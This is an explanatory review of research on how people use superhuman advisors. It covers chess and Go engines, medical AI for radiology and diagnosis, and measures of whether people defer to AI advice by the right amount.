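Barthelemy (2025), in *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans*, estimated how hard it is to follow an engine's reasoning. An engine bases its assessment on a sequence of best moves for both sides. Barthelemy assumed that a player's chance of finding each move depends on the gap in value, Δ, between the best move and the second best:

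chance of finding the best move = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/Δ₀))

Both quantities are in hundredths of a pawn. Δ₀ describes how small a difference the player can notice. Barthelemy set it at 10 for experts, 50 for intermediate players and 100 for beginners.

If the best move is half a pawn better than any alternative at every step, an expert has about a 95% chance of finding eight in a row, four for each side. An intermediate player has about an 8% chance, and a beginner about 2%. Barthelemy applied this model to about 9,500 positions from 100 games at the 2023 World Rapid Championship and concluded that engine assessments often depend on sequences that most players could not find. The model overstates the problem when the two best moves are almost equally good, because the best one is hard to identify but choosing the other makes little difference.

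In *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026) tested whether advice could account for the player's limits. They trained a neural network on 256 million positions from online games between people rated 400 to 2,800. For any rating in that range, the network predicts which move a person would play and the result they can expect (Vʰ), so it can recommend the move that maximises Vʰ.

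The researchers first simulated games in which a player received one piece of advice and then continued alone, using 100,000 positions at each of five ratings from 800 to 2,400. Moves chosen for the player's own level led to more wins than Stockfish's moves at every rating, but the advantage was only slightly over 2 percentage points at 800 and about 0.3 points at 2,400. Stronger players are better at following up the engine's move, so they have less need for advice tailored to their level.

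The advantage of personalised advice shrank when players got advice often, since they no longer had to continue alone. In simulations of whole games, personalised advice still beat Stockfish's for players rated 800 when they got help on up to half of their moves. For players rated 2,400, it was better only when they got help on up to about 5% of moves, and Stockfish's advice won more games above that level.

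The researchers then recruited 20 people through chess clubs, who played 600 games. Each game began just after one of three moves: an ordinary human move, Stockfish's choice or the personalised recommendation. The participants played on without help against the network, which was set to a similar rating. Among players rated below 2,000, the personalised moves led to significantly more wins than either alternative. The gap exceeded 35 percentage points at the lowest level. Among the strongest players, the personalised moves did no better than Stockfish's.

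An ordinary player should expect much smaller gaps than these. The researchers used only positions where they predicted an advantage of at least 20 points, because detecting the typical difference could have taken tens of thousands of games. The opponent was also the same network that had helped choose the moves, so some recommendations may have exploited its weaknesses. The experiment shows that the strongest move can be poor advice for someone who has to play on alone, but it doesn't show that this is usually the case.

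### Naming the move or flagging the moment

An advisor can also tell a player that a decision is important without saying what to do. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues call this an attention signal, and they use the term action signal for advice that recommends a particular move. They compared the two in an experiment with about 300 chess players from 55 countries, including 36 with master titles. The participants played full games in which they received either action signals or attention signals at critical moments, or no help.

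Players who got the best move did better on that turn, but on later turns without help they made more mistakes and took longer to decide. The researchers call this the "uncharted waters" effect. Attention signals helped less with the immediate decision, but players who got them also did better on the moves that followed.

Poulidis and colleagues attribute the later mistakes to reduced effort and a break in concentration, because a player who is given the answer does not have to work through the position. But the recommended move could also have led to a position that was harder to play. Narayanan and colleagues' experiment supports the second explanation. Their participants did not choose the first move in any of the three conditions, so differences in how hard they thought about it can't explain why some positions led to better results than others. Researchers could separate the two causes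 by comparing people who found the engine's move themselves with people who were given it, starting from the same position.

Despite the later mistakes, both kinds of signal were better than no help. Expert players got over 70% of the benefit of action signals from attention signals alone, while less experienced players got less. Someone who only wants to win the current game is therefore usually better off taking the suggested move. An attention signal is more appealing for a strong player who wants to keep making their own decisions, or for anyone who will soon have to play without the advisor.

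Telling a player to look for something special at a particular moment is still substantial help. Players get no such signal in an ordinary game, and it can make the move much easier to find. The advisor must also recognise these moments reliably, which is harder to arrange in most jobs than in chess.

### Learning from superhuman play

People can also study a superior advisor's choices to make better decisions without it. The largest body of evidence comes from the board game Go. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Its 37th move in one of their games astonished commentators, and players still discuss it.

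*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin et al., 2023) compared more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021 with the moves a superhuman program would have chosen. The quality of the professionals' moves improved significantly after superhuman programs appeared. The players also made more moves that had not appeared before in the recorded games, and these new moves became better on average.

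The timing suggests that players learned from the programs, though other changes in training may have contributed. Some of the improvement could also have come from memorising the openings the programs play most. The increase in new moves suggests that players also explored more, perhaps because the programs had shown that some traditional rules were wrong. Using a program to grade the moves favours people who play like it, but this is a minor concern when the program is so much stronger than them.

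Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to teach ideas from AlphaZero to four of the world's best grandmasters. They searched the program's neural network for concepts, meaning patterns of activity that corresponded to plans. They kept the concepts that contained something missing from human games and that they could teach to another AI system, then found positions that illustrated each one.

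In one of these positions, most players would capture on the side of the board where they are already attacking. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to regroup on the other side, which the researchers say is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

Four grandmasters tried to solve selected chess positions, studied AlphaZero's moves in them, and were then tested again. All four chose AlphaZero's moves more often than before. Their comments also suggested that they understood the plans behind the moves, so it seems people can learn at least some of what makes the program superhuman. But the study only compared four players with their own earlier results, so some of the improvement could have come from practice with this kind of puzzle. It also didn't measure whether they went on to win more games.

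Ordinary players may learn less from engines because of how they use them. In *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity* (2024), Riedl and Bogert studied 52,000 people on an online chess platform where players can ask an engine for feedback on their finished games. People were much more likely to ask after a success than after a failure, although feedback on failures improved their later play and feedback on successes made it worse. Stronger players asked more often, especially after failures, and benefited more, so access to the same superhuman engine widened the gap between strong and weak players.

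## Medicine where software matches or beats doctors

Chess engines can be judged by the games they win, but medicine has no equivalent contest because, for some patients, nobody learns the right answer. Claims that software is "better than doctors" therefore rest on different tests for different tasks, and some give much stronger evidence than others.

### What software has beaten doctors at

Researchers usually grade an image-reading program by how closely it agrees with a panel of specialists. This is a reasonable test of skill, but it can't reveal errors that the whole panel shares. Follow-up tests rarely reveal these errors either, because many chest conditions have no definitive test, and where one exists, doctors order it mainly for patients they already suspect are ill.

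In studies of diagnosis from written cases, doctors grade the answers against a known diagnosis or a scoring guide. A much-discussed example is Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues' *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (2024), later published in *Science*. According to the health-technology publication DHInsights, five of its six experiments drew on published cases and earlier studies, and the sixth used the records of real patients at a Boston hospital. Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *Study shows LLMs can diagnose ER patients more accurately than physicians*, reports that OpenAI's o1 model gave the correct diagnosis or one very close to it in 67% of early emergency cases, compared with about 50–55% for physicians.

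The emergency cases are the better evidence because nobody had edited the records to point to a clear diagnosis. They still test only the ability to draw conclusions from a record, not to examine the patient or decide what to ask. Newer models have since overtaken o1, so its lead probably understates what software can now do with the same records.

Screening allows the most convincing test because researchers can randomly assign thousands of people to screening with or without software, then see who develops cancer after a clear result. A Swedish trial did this for mammography, and its results suggest that software can improve screening in practice. But the software in that trial both advised doctors and determined how many of them would look at each image. Experiments on advice alone have been less encouraging.

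### Radiologists with a more accurate AI

The most detailed of these experiments is Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues' *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients of Stanford's hospitals. For each condition, they estimated the probability that the patient had it and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

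The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw an AI system's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, such as the referring doctor's notes and laboratory results. The AI was trained on over 224,000 X-rays but received only the image, so the history gave radiologists information that the AI lacked. The researchers measured accuracy against the judgments of five chest specialists at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital.

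Most participants read each patient's X-ray only once. A smaller group read the same 60 patients' X-rays under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so they would forget their earlier answers. Another group read 50 X-rays first without the AI and then with it. In the last two groups, the researchers could see how each radiologist changed their mind about the same patient.

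The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. They had good reason to know it was capable, since they had read about its past performance and studied its output for 50 example patients. In a closing survey, only 16% thought it was inaccurate. Showing them its predictions reduced the average gap between their probabilities and the AI's by 18%.

Yet the radiologists' average accuracy did not improve. Clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%. Carelessness probably doesn't explain the result, because bonuses for accuracy made no significant difference and the radiologists performed about as well as those who had originally read the same X-rays at Stanford.

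Gains and losses cancelled out in the average. Seeing the AI's prediction made radiologists more accurate when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, but less accurate when it was uncertain. It also improved accuracy among radiologists who were uncertain themselves and reduced it among those who were already confident that the condition was absent. The AI was confident that a condition was present on too few X-rays to draw firm conclusions about those cases.

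A radiologist who correctly combined the AI's prediction with their own opinion would never lose accuracy on average from seeing the prediction, because they could always ignore it. The losses therefore suggest that radiologists combined the two incorrectly.

### Counting the same shadow twice

The researchers identified two such mistakes. Doctors gave the AI too little weight, which the researchers call automation neglect. They also treated its prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. Correlation neglect is a related term for the general tendency to overlook what two sources have in common.

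Suppose 10% of patients have a certain condition. A radiologist notices a faint shadow on an X-ray and puts the chance at 40%. The AI also estimates 40%, based on the same shadow. If it used no other evidence, its estimate adds no information, and the radiologist should stay at 40%.

A radiologist who treats the prediction as independent will reason differently:

- Before anyone looks at the X-ray, the odds are 1 to 9.
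- The radiologist's reading changes the odds to 2 to 3, which multiplies them by 6.
- The AI's identical reading seems to justify multiplying them by 6 again.
- The odds become 4 to 1, or a probability of 80%.

The shadow has counted twice, and the radiologist is now fairly sure of something that the evidence makes less likely than not.

The same mistake of treating the AI's prediction as separate evidence can push someone in the wrong direction. Suppose the radiologist estimates a 60% chance of disease and the AI estimates 30%. Since both estimates are based on the same image, the AI's lower estimate should usually be reassuring. But 30% is well above the 10% of patients who have the condition, so someone who treats it as separate evidence will raise their estimate to about 85%. This explains why unsure predictions did the most harm, because when a condition is fairly rare, even a doubtful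 prediction looks like new evidence of disease.

To estimate how large each mistake was, the researchers fitted an equation to the radiologists' answers:

log(reported odds) = b × log(evidence from the AI) + d × log(own odds)

The "evidence from the AI" is the factor by which its prediction should multiply the odds. A perfect reasoner would calculate that factor after allowing for what they had already seen, and would give a weight of 1 to both the AI's evidence (b) and their own (d). The best-fitting version leaves out this allowance, with b at 0.26 and d at 0.88. The radiologists therefore behaved as if the AI's evidence were independent of their own, but gave it far less weight.

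The two mistakes partly offset each other. With these weights, the radiologist in the first example would report about 53% after seeing the AI's prediction. That is much better than 80% but still too high, and the remaining error could change the decision about follow-up.

The next table groups the radiologists' readings by how assuming independence would distort the AI's evidence. Error is the difference, in percentage points, between the reported probability and the specialists' answer.

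| If the radiologist assumed independence, the AI's evidence would be | Share of readings | Change in error after seeing the AI |
|---|---|---|
| In the right direction and not too strong | 25.1% | −9.5 |
| In the right direction but too strong | 52.4% | +3.2 |
| In the wrong direction | 22.5% | +4.2 |

The three changes add up to almost exactly zero when weighted by how common they are. The AI improved a quarter of readings by a large amount and worsened the rest by smaller amounts.

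Underweighting the AI could not have produced this pattern alone, because someone who makes only that mistake still improves, only by less than they could. Correcting only the underweighting could make judgments worse, because a radiologist who still counted shared evidence twice would then give the second count full weight. As in the formula for combining estimates, shared information is a reason to defer to the better source instead of adding its opinion to one's own.

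Interviewed by Krass (2025) in *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings–and How to Fix Them*, Moehring contrasts the radiologists with the fact-checkers in an earlier experiment. The fact-checkers had mainly overrated their own information, whereas the radiologists judged the value of their own readings fairly accurately but undervalued the AI's.

About 48% of the radiologists improved with the AI. Neither experience nor accuracy without the AI reliably predicted who would benefit. However, Martin (2026) found in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* that radiologists with a more realistic view of their own accuracy gained more.

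The experiment is a limited guide to current practice because the AI was an academic system from 2019 that gave only probabilities, with no explanation. Its measured accuracy also depends on the specialists' opinion being a good standard, although the results hardly changed when the researchers built the standard in other ways or left out doubtful cases.

### Two years of use in a hospital system

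Radiologists might learn to use an AI better over months of daily work. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced software that detects pulmonary embolism, a blockage in a lung artery. The radiologists interpreted more than 100,000 scans.

The radiologists agreed with the software on 97% of the scans it called clear and 84% of those it flagged. They rejected 30% of its flags at first, but only 12% by the second year. In the forecasting experiments, by contrast, people lost confidence in a model after seeing its mistakes. Radiologists see far more cases, though, and can usually recheck the scan to see whether a flag makes sense.

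The radiologists may have agreed with the flags more often because they learned that the flags were usually right, or because they stopped checking them so carefully, so the increase isn't necessarily an improvement. Their monthly workload nearly doubled over the period, which could encourage either. Patient mortality did not change, so there is no sign of serious harm, but most diagnostic errors would not show up in death rates.

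Some radiologists rejected half of the flags, while others accepted nearly all of them. Unless their patients or skills were very different, they can't all have been deferring by the right amount.

### When doctors consult a language model

A chatbot can take in a patient's history as well as test results, and a doctor can question it. The first well-known trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), found that this was not enough. In late 2023, the trial gave 50 US doctors an hour to work through up to six difficult cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, along with their usual reference sources, while the rest had only the usual sources.

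The doctors listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, their final diagnosis and what they would do next. Graders who didn't know which group a doctor was in scored the whole answer. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

The trial can't establish whether the doctors saw excellent advice and rejected it. When GPT-4 worked alone, the researchers gave it each case with instructions they had refined in advance. The doctors wrote their own questions, so many may never have seen an answer that would have scored 92%. *Augmentation or erosion* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, points out that the trial didn't test any of the proposed explanations, which include poor questions and attachment to a first impression. It also notes that the results rule out a large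 benefit but not a modest one.

In a second trial by many of the same researchers, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 doctors described how they would treat and manage patients, and those with GPT-4 did score modestly higher than those without it. Doctors can add a good suggestion to a treatment plan without admitting a mistake, which may make such advice easier to accept than advice that contradicts their diagnosis.

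A trial in Pakistan found a much larger benefit. A team at the university LUMS gave 60 doctors 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to recognise its mistakes, then let half of them consult GPT-4o. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports that, among the 58 doctors who finished the trial, average scores were 71.4% with the model and 42.6% without it.

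Both groups had the training, so the trial doesn't prove that training solves the problem. It shows that access to the model helped trained doctors, but untrained doctors might have gained just as much. The doctors without AI also scored far lower than their American counterparts had, which left more room for improvement, although the two trials' scores aren't directly comparable.

Even the trained doctors scored 11.5 points lower than GPT-4o alone. Still, LUMS reports that doctors outperformed the model in 31% of cases, apparently because the model missed warning signs or facts about the patient's circumstances. Doctors may be justified in overriding the model in such cases, if they can recognise them in time.

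More recent results suggest that doctors now follow good advice from a language model more readily. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians' accuracy on a set of questions rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with a model's help. When a doctor's own answer was wrong and the model's was right, the doctor switched 64% of the time. The average was 34% in the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, though the tasks and AI systems were very different.

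### Planted errors and persuasive citations

The LUMS group's training had covered how to evaluate AI answers critically, so a trial in mid-2025 tested whether doctors with such training would catch serious mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes 44 doctors in Pakistan who worked through six cases and could choose to consult GPT-4o's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

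Doctors who got only unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on average, compared with 73.3% for those whose recommendations contained planted errors in three cases. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. If the errors affected only those three cases, the doctors' scores on them fell by about 28 points. The errors also reduced the share of cases in which the doctor's first-choice diagnosis was right, from 90.5% to 76.1%.

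NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted the model, so the errors probably had an even larger effect on those who read them. But no group worked without AI, and the model was wrong far more often than doctors would expect, so the trial can't show whether doctors would be better off without the model. It does show that bad advice can still mislead them after 20 hours of training.

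Citations can make the problem worse. In the trial with 46 physicians, researchers compared answers with and without a supporting citation.

| | No supporting citation | Supporting citation |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor was wrong and adopted correct advice | 34% | 77% |
| Doctor was right and resisted wrong advice | 92% | 35% |

A citation made doctors much more willing to accept the model's answer but worse at judging whether it was right. Their d′, the measure of discrimination introduced earlier, fell from about 1.0 to 0.35. The comparison is imperfect, because questions on which the model could find a source may have differed in other ways. Doctors still gained overall, since the model was right more often than they were.

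In another trial, reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, three of which contained serious planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and a red, amber or green rating of each recommendation, based on the opinions of three other AI models. That half scored 7.6 points higher than the rest.

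Unlike a citation from the model itself, the ratings came from three other models that had no part in the original answer. Those models can easily spot a mistake that a researcher inserted, but the ratings may work less well on mistakes that a leading model makes unprompted, because the other models may share them.

Nearly all of these trials used written cases, but *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested an AI that listened and made suggestions while doctors were still questioning a simulated patient. Advice at that stage can affect which facts the doctor collects as well as what the doctor concludes. A wrong suggestion might therefore keep the doctor from collecting the evidence that would show it was wrong.

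### Learning from misclassified patients

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether doctors who follow bad advice notice when patients don't respond as predicted, using an invented disease and drug. Doctors saw 60 fictitious patients. An AI had labelled half of them highly sensitive to the drug and half less sensitive. The doctors chose whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

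The patients' labels were unrelated to whether they recovered. In the first experiment, with 105 doctors, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 doctors, the drug did nothing, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The doctors then rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100 for each group.

| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Less sensitive" patients | Correct rating |
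|---|---|---|---|
| Effective drug: share treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Effective drug: average rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug: share treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Useless drug: average rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the labels led doctors to withhold a good drug from an average of 13 of the 30 "less sensitive" patients. Since the drug raised the chance of recovery by 50 percentage points, between six and seven fewer patients recovered on average.

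The doctors' choices also limited what they could learn. They treated about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients, which left only about three to show what happened without the drug. A high recovery rate among treated patients then looks like proof that both the drug and the label work. People who follow an advisor closely risk no longer collecting the evidence that could show the advisor is wrong.

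Too few comparisons can't explain everything, however. In the second experiment, doctors treated about 11 of the "less sensitive" patients and left 19 untreated, and the two groups recovered equally often. That was enough to suggest the drug did little, yet the average rating was 47. Whether or not an AI encourages them to, people often credit a treatment when most patients would have recovered anyway.

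It may not have mattered much that the labels came from an AI. An earlier study by the same researchers found a similar pattern among members of the public, and the new experiments had no group that saw the same labels from a human source. Doctors' attitudes toward AI did not predict how they treated patients. The participants had identified themselves as doctors on a survey website, and they knew nothing about the patients except the label. They might have questioned the label sooner if they'd had a real patient's history to consider.

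### Dividing the work instead of giving advice

The Swedish mammography trial, which involved about 106,000 women, used software differently. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the trial's AI group, software first gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist read those with lower scores and two read those with the highest. The radiologists could also see the software's score and its marks on suspicious areas.

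Gommers and colleagues published the final results in The Lancet in January 2026. Screening with the software detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for the usual two readers, and did not cause more false alarms. Earlier results showed that it reduced the number of readings by 44%.

The detection rates are the share of all known cancers that screening found. The rest are "interval" cancers, which appeared before the next appointment. Screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.0 without it, while interval cancers fell only from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000, a 12% drop that was not statistically significant. Even if interval cancers had not fallen, the extra cancers found at screening would have raised the detection rate to about 78%.

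Most of the improvement therefore comes from finding extra cancers at screening. Many of these may be dangerous tumours caught early, but some may grow too slowly to ever cause harm. Even on a cautious reading, the software did at least about as well as the usual method with far less work, a better result than in most trials of AI advice.

A doctor who gets advice from software has two opinions about the same image and no reliable way to combine them. Dividing the work at least partly avoids that problem, because the software's score determines how much human attention an image gets, and the radiologist then judges as usual whether it shows cancer. But the Swedish radiologists also saw the software's marks, so the trial can't separate the benefit of better sorting from the benefit of better advice.

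Agarwal and colleagues used their chest X-ray experiment to calculate how best to divide cases between radiologists and an AI. When the AI predicted with high confidence that a condition was absent, it was more accurate alone than a radiologist who could see its prediction. When its prediction was uncertain, radiologists were better. The best policy was therefore to give each case either to the AI or to a radiologist, and rarely to a radiologist with the AI's help.

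The right way to divide cases between radiologists and the AI depends on how much a missed diagnosis costs. For one common finding, the AI would decide almost every case if a miss cost less than $100. If a miss cost enough, radiologists would take part in 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. Compared with having a radiologist read everything, that arrangement would lead to better decisions and save about $4.90 per patient in radiologists' time.

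These savings come from letting the AI decide some cases alone, whereas a radiologist still read every mammogram in Sweden. Without a radiologist who might catch an error, delegating a case requires much stronger evidence that the AI's confidence is justified. The calculation also considers one condition at a time, while a real X-ray may show several. And radiologists who know they see only the difficult cases may read them differently.

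### Whether doctors lose skill

Doctors who rely on software for long enough may become worse at working without it. The best-known evidence is a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. Four Polish clinics introduced software that highlights possible growths on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Doctors then used it for some examinations but not others, depending on the date.

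The researchers compared only examinations done without AI, in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. The 19 doctors, all highly experienced, found at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

A fall of six percentage points would matter a great deal to patients if the software caused it. But the study compared two periods instead of randomly assigning doctors to use AI, so something else that changed between them could have caused the fall. Critics pointed out that the clinics' total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, and busier doctors may search less thoroughly. Some also doubted that experts who had done thousands of examinations could lose a skill in three months.

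In the examinations with AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is also below the 28.4% they found before they had any software. Randomized trials have generally found that such software increases detection, so this suggests that the patients or the working conditions had changed. Deskilling could still explain part of the fall, but probably not all of it.

Doctors may also have kept their skill but used it less. Someone used to alerts may wait for one even when the software is off, much as chess players made more mistakes on later moves after getting help from an engine. A lapse in attention should be easier to reverse than a lost ability. To distinguish the two, researchers would need to follow doctors for longer and test whether their detection recovers after a period without AI.

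### Patients who prefer a human

Patients also decide whose judgement to accept, and many have preferred a doctor's even when they were told that a computer was equally accurate. In *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge offered students a free stress assessment, saying that the provider had been right in 82–85% of past cases. Of the students offered a doctor, 40% signed up, compared with 26% of those offered a computer.

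The researchers attribute this to people's belief that a machine can't account for what is unusual about them. That fits the later meta-analysis by Qin and colleagues, in which people preferred humans for personal matters even when AI seemed more capable. The belief is sometimes right, since an AI that sees only an X-ray misses the patient's history, as the radiology experiment showed. But it is a poor reason to reject a system that has the same information as the doctor and uses it better.

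People objected less to medical software when a doctor kept the final decision. This reassures patients but may not improve their care, because a doctor who overrules a better system will often make the diagnosis worse. Patients can also discourage doctors from seeking advice. Arkes, Shaffer and Medow found in 2007 that people thought less of a doctor's ability if the doctor used a computer to help diagnose. These studies predate chatbots, and the average preference for humans has since shrunk.

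### How liability affects the choice

The law can give doctors reasons to follow or override advice, and those reasons may have little to do with the advice's accuracy. In *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the legal scholars Price, Gerke and Cohen explain that US courts generally judge doctors by the standard of care, meaning what a competent doctor would normally do. If an AI correctly recommends an unusual dose of a drug, a doctor who ignores it and gives the usual dose is probably safe from a lawsuit, even if the patient suffers, but a doctor who follows similar advice that turns out to be wrong may be liable.

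Doctors are then safest using the AI only to confirm what they would have done anyway, which wastes most of its advantage in accuracy.

Jurors may be less hostile to AI than this implies. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 US adults to judge doctors in invented cases where a patient was harmed. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged doctors who accepted its advice more favourably than those who rejected it. When it recommended unusual care, they did not similarly favour doctors who rejected its advice.

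Doctors who wrongly override software may also be blamed more for the mistake. In a 2025 experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, mock jurors considered a radiologist who had missed bleeding in the brain. About 56% sided with the patient when there was no AI, compared with 73% when an AI had detected the bleeding and the radiologist had disagreed. A radiologist who expects this reaction may accept doubtful flags to avoid blame, leading to unnecessary tests for healthy patients.

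Agarwal and colleagues checked whether fear of liability could explain their results. If that fear made radiologists reluctant to rule anything out, they would raise their estimate of a condition's probability when the AI's was higher but never lower it when the AI's was lower. The radiologists did lower their estimates when the AI rated a condition very unlikely. But they were reading past patients' X-rays and could not be sued over a mistake, so fear of liability may have a stronger effect in a hospital.

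## Measuring whether someone defers the right amount

In the hospital system that introduced software to detect blocked lung arteries, some radiologists rejected half of its flags and others accepted nearly all of them. Those rates alone can't show who was deferring well, because a radiologist who rejects half of the flags might be catching the software's mistakes or rejecting correct flags. To find out which, researchers would need to know what the radiologist thought before seeing each flag and whether the patient actually had a blocked artery.

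### Keeping a log and sorting the disagreements

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, adapted the judge-advisor experiment for this purpose. For yes-or-no decisions, the procedure is:

1. Ask the person for an answer before they see any advice, and record it.
2. Show them the advice.
3. Record their final answer.
4. When the correct answer becomes available, mark the first answer, the advice and the final answer as right or wrong.
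5. Set aside the cases where the first answer matched the advice, and sort the rest by who was right and whether the person switched.

The last step leaves out agreements because they reveal little about deference.

Suppose a log covers 1,000 cases. The person's first answer is right in 700 and the advisor is right in 950, and their errors are independent. They agree on 680 cases, where both are right in 665 and both are wrong in 15, and they disagree on the other 320.

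| | Switched to the advice | Kept own answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor right | 97 | 188 | 285 |
| Person right | 7 | 28 | 35 |
| Total | 104 | 216 | 320 |

The log is invented, but this person accepts correct and wrong advice at about the average rates Berger and colleagues found in their ten datasets.

Schemmer and colleagues calculate two ratios from such a table. Relative AI reliance is the share of the advisor's useful corrections that the person accepted, and relative self-reliance is the share of the person's own correct answers that survived wrong advice:

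relative AI reliance = 97 / 285 = 0.34

relative self-reliance = 28 / 35 = 0.80

Someone who always knew whom to believe would score 1 on both. In the signal detection model, the same acceptance rates (34% of correct opposing advice and 20% of wrong opposing advice) gave a discrimination score (d′) of 0.43 and a general tendency to reject advice (c) of 0.63.

The person's final answers were right in 665 + 97 + 28 = 790 cases. Always following the advisor would have given 950 correct answers, so the person got 160 fewer right by using their own judgement. That is the 188 useful corrections they rejected minus the 28 advisor errors they caught.

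### What a supervisor should change

A supervisor should look first at the number of lost answers, 160, because it measures how much there is to gain. If only 5 answers had been lost, the other numbers would hardly matter.

The loss here is large because the person turned down about two thirds of the corrections they were offered (a relative AI reliance of 0.34), so the supervisor should get them to accept more advice. The value of c also suggests that they accept too little. It should be well below zero when the advisor is much more accurate than the person, but this person's is well above zero.

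Someone who never listens to advice would have a relative self-reliance of 1, so the score of 0.80 is not necessarily a strength. Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment shows how easily this ratio can mislead. They asked 200 people whether hotel reviews were genuine, and chose the reviews so that the AI was right on half of them. Participants who saw the AI's verdict without an explanation had a relative AI reliance of 0.30 and a relative self-reliance of 0.72. The researchers took the second figure as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But these participants accepted about 30% of correct advice and 28% of wrong advice (a d′ of only about 0.04), so they mostly kept their own answers whether the AI was right or not.

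Another group in that experiment also saw which words had influenced the AI. They accepted 39% of correct advice and 31% of wrong advice, which gives a d′ of about 0.2. The explanations may have helped a little, though the rise in relative AI reliance was only just significant.

A low d′ means the person chooses overrides poorly. Whether it is worth improving those choices depends on how good the advisor is. On the fake hotel reviews in Berger and colleagues' data, where people did little better than chance, accepting more advice would have improved their results considerably. In another dataset, people judging whether book reviews were positive were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%. Their readiness to switch was already about right, so they could have gained much only by getting better at telling good advice from bad. The person in the log is much closer to the hotel-review case.

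The 0.34 comes from 285 cases and is uncertain by about five or six percentage points either way. The 0.80 comes from only 35, so the true figure could plausibly be from 0.64 to 0.90. Someone who couldn't tell good advice from bad at all would still produce a gap as large as the one between 34% and 20% about one time in ten. So even after 1,000 cases, the supervisor can be sure that the person accepts too little advice, but not that they can tell good advice from bad at all.

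### Why agreement rates and trust questionnaires mislead

A simpler measure is how often the final answer matches the advice. In the log, they match in 784 of 1,000 cases, but in 680 of those the person had already given the same answer before seeing the advice, so the match rate could overstate how cooperative the person is.

Counting only correct and wrong final answers can be worse. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies, about ten of which used a method that ignores people's first answers. This method counts every wrong answer that matches wrong advice as over-reliance, even if the person would have given it anyway. It also divides the number of rejected corrections by all the cases where the advice was correct, including those where the person already agreed with it. The table applies both methods to the same log.

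| | Ignoring first answers | Disagreements only |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice accepted | 22 of 50 (44%) | 7 of 35 (20%) |
| Correct advice rejected | 188 of 950 (20%) | 188 of 285 (66%) |

A supervisor who used the left-hand column would conclude that the person trusted the advisor too much and might tell them to be more sceptical, which would make the real problem worse.

The switching rate avoids this mistake because it covers only disagreements, a restriction that *Knowing About Knowing* also adopts. The person in the log switched on 104 of 320 disagreements, or 32.5%. But the rate doesn't distinguish switches to correct advice from switches to wrong advice. The person would have been right in 804 cases if all 104 switches had been to correct advice, but in 734 if the switches had included all 35 of the advisor's errors.

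A combined score for "appropriate reliance" can obscure the same distinction. In Mishra and colleagues' used-car experiment, adding written explanations raised such a score by 2.1 points when people saw only the AI's overall verdict and by 3.8 points when they also saw its separate assessments. But people got no better at telling correct advice from wrong advice. Because most of the AI's advice was right, following it more often could raise the score.

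People's answers to questionnaires about how much they trust an advisor, or feel they rely on it, are only loosely related to what they do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of their own reliance on an AI correlated at 0.43 with how often they followed its advice, so the ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, average trust was almost identical with and without explanations (4.40 and 4.45 on a seven-point scale), although the two groups differed in how much correct advice they accepted.

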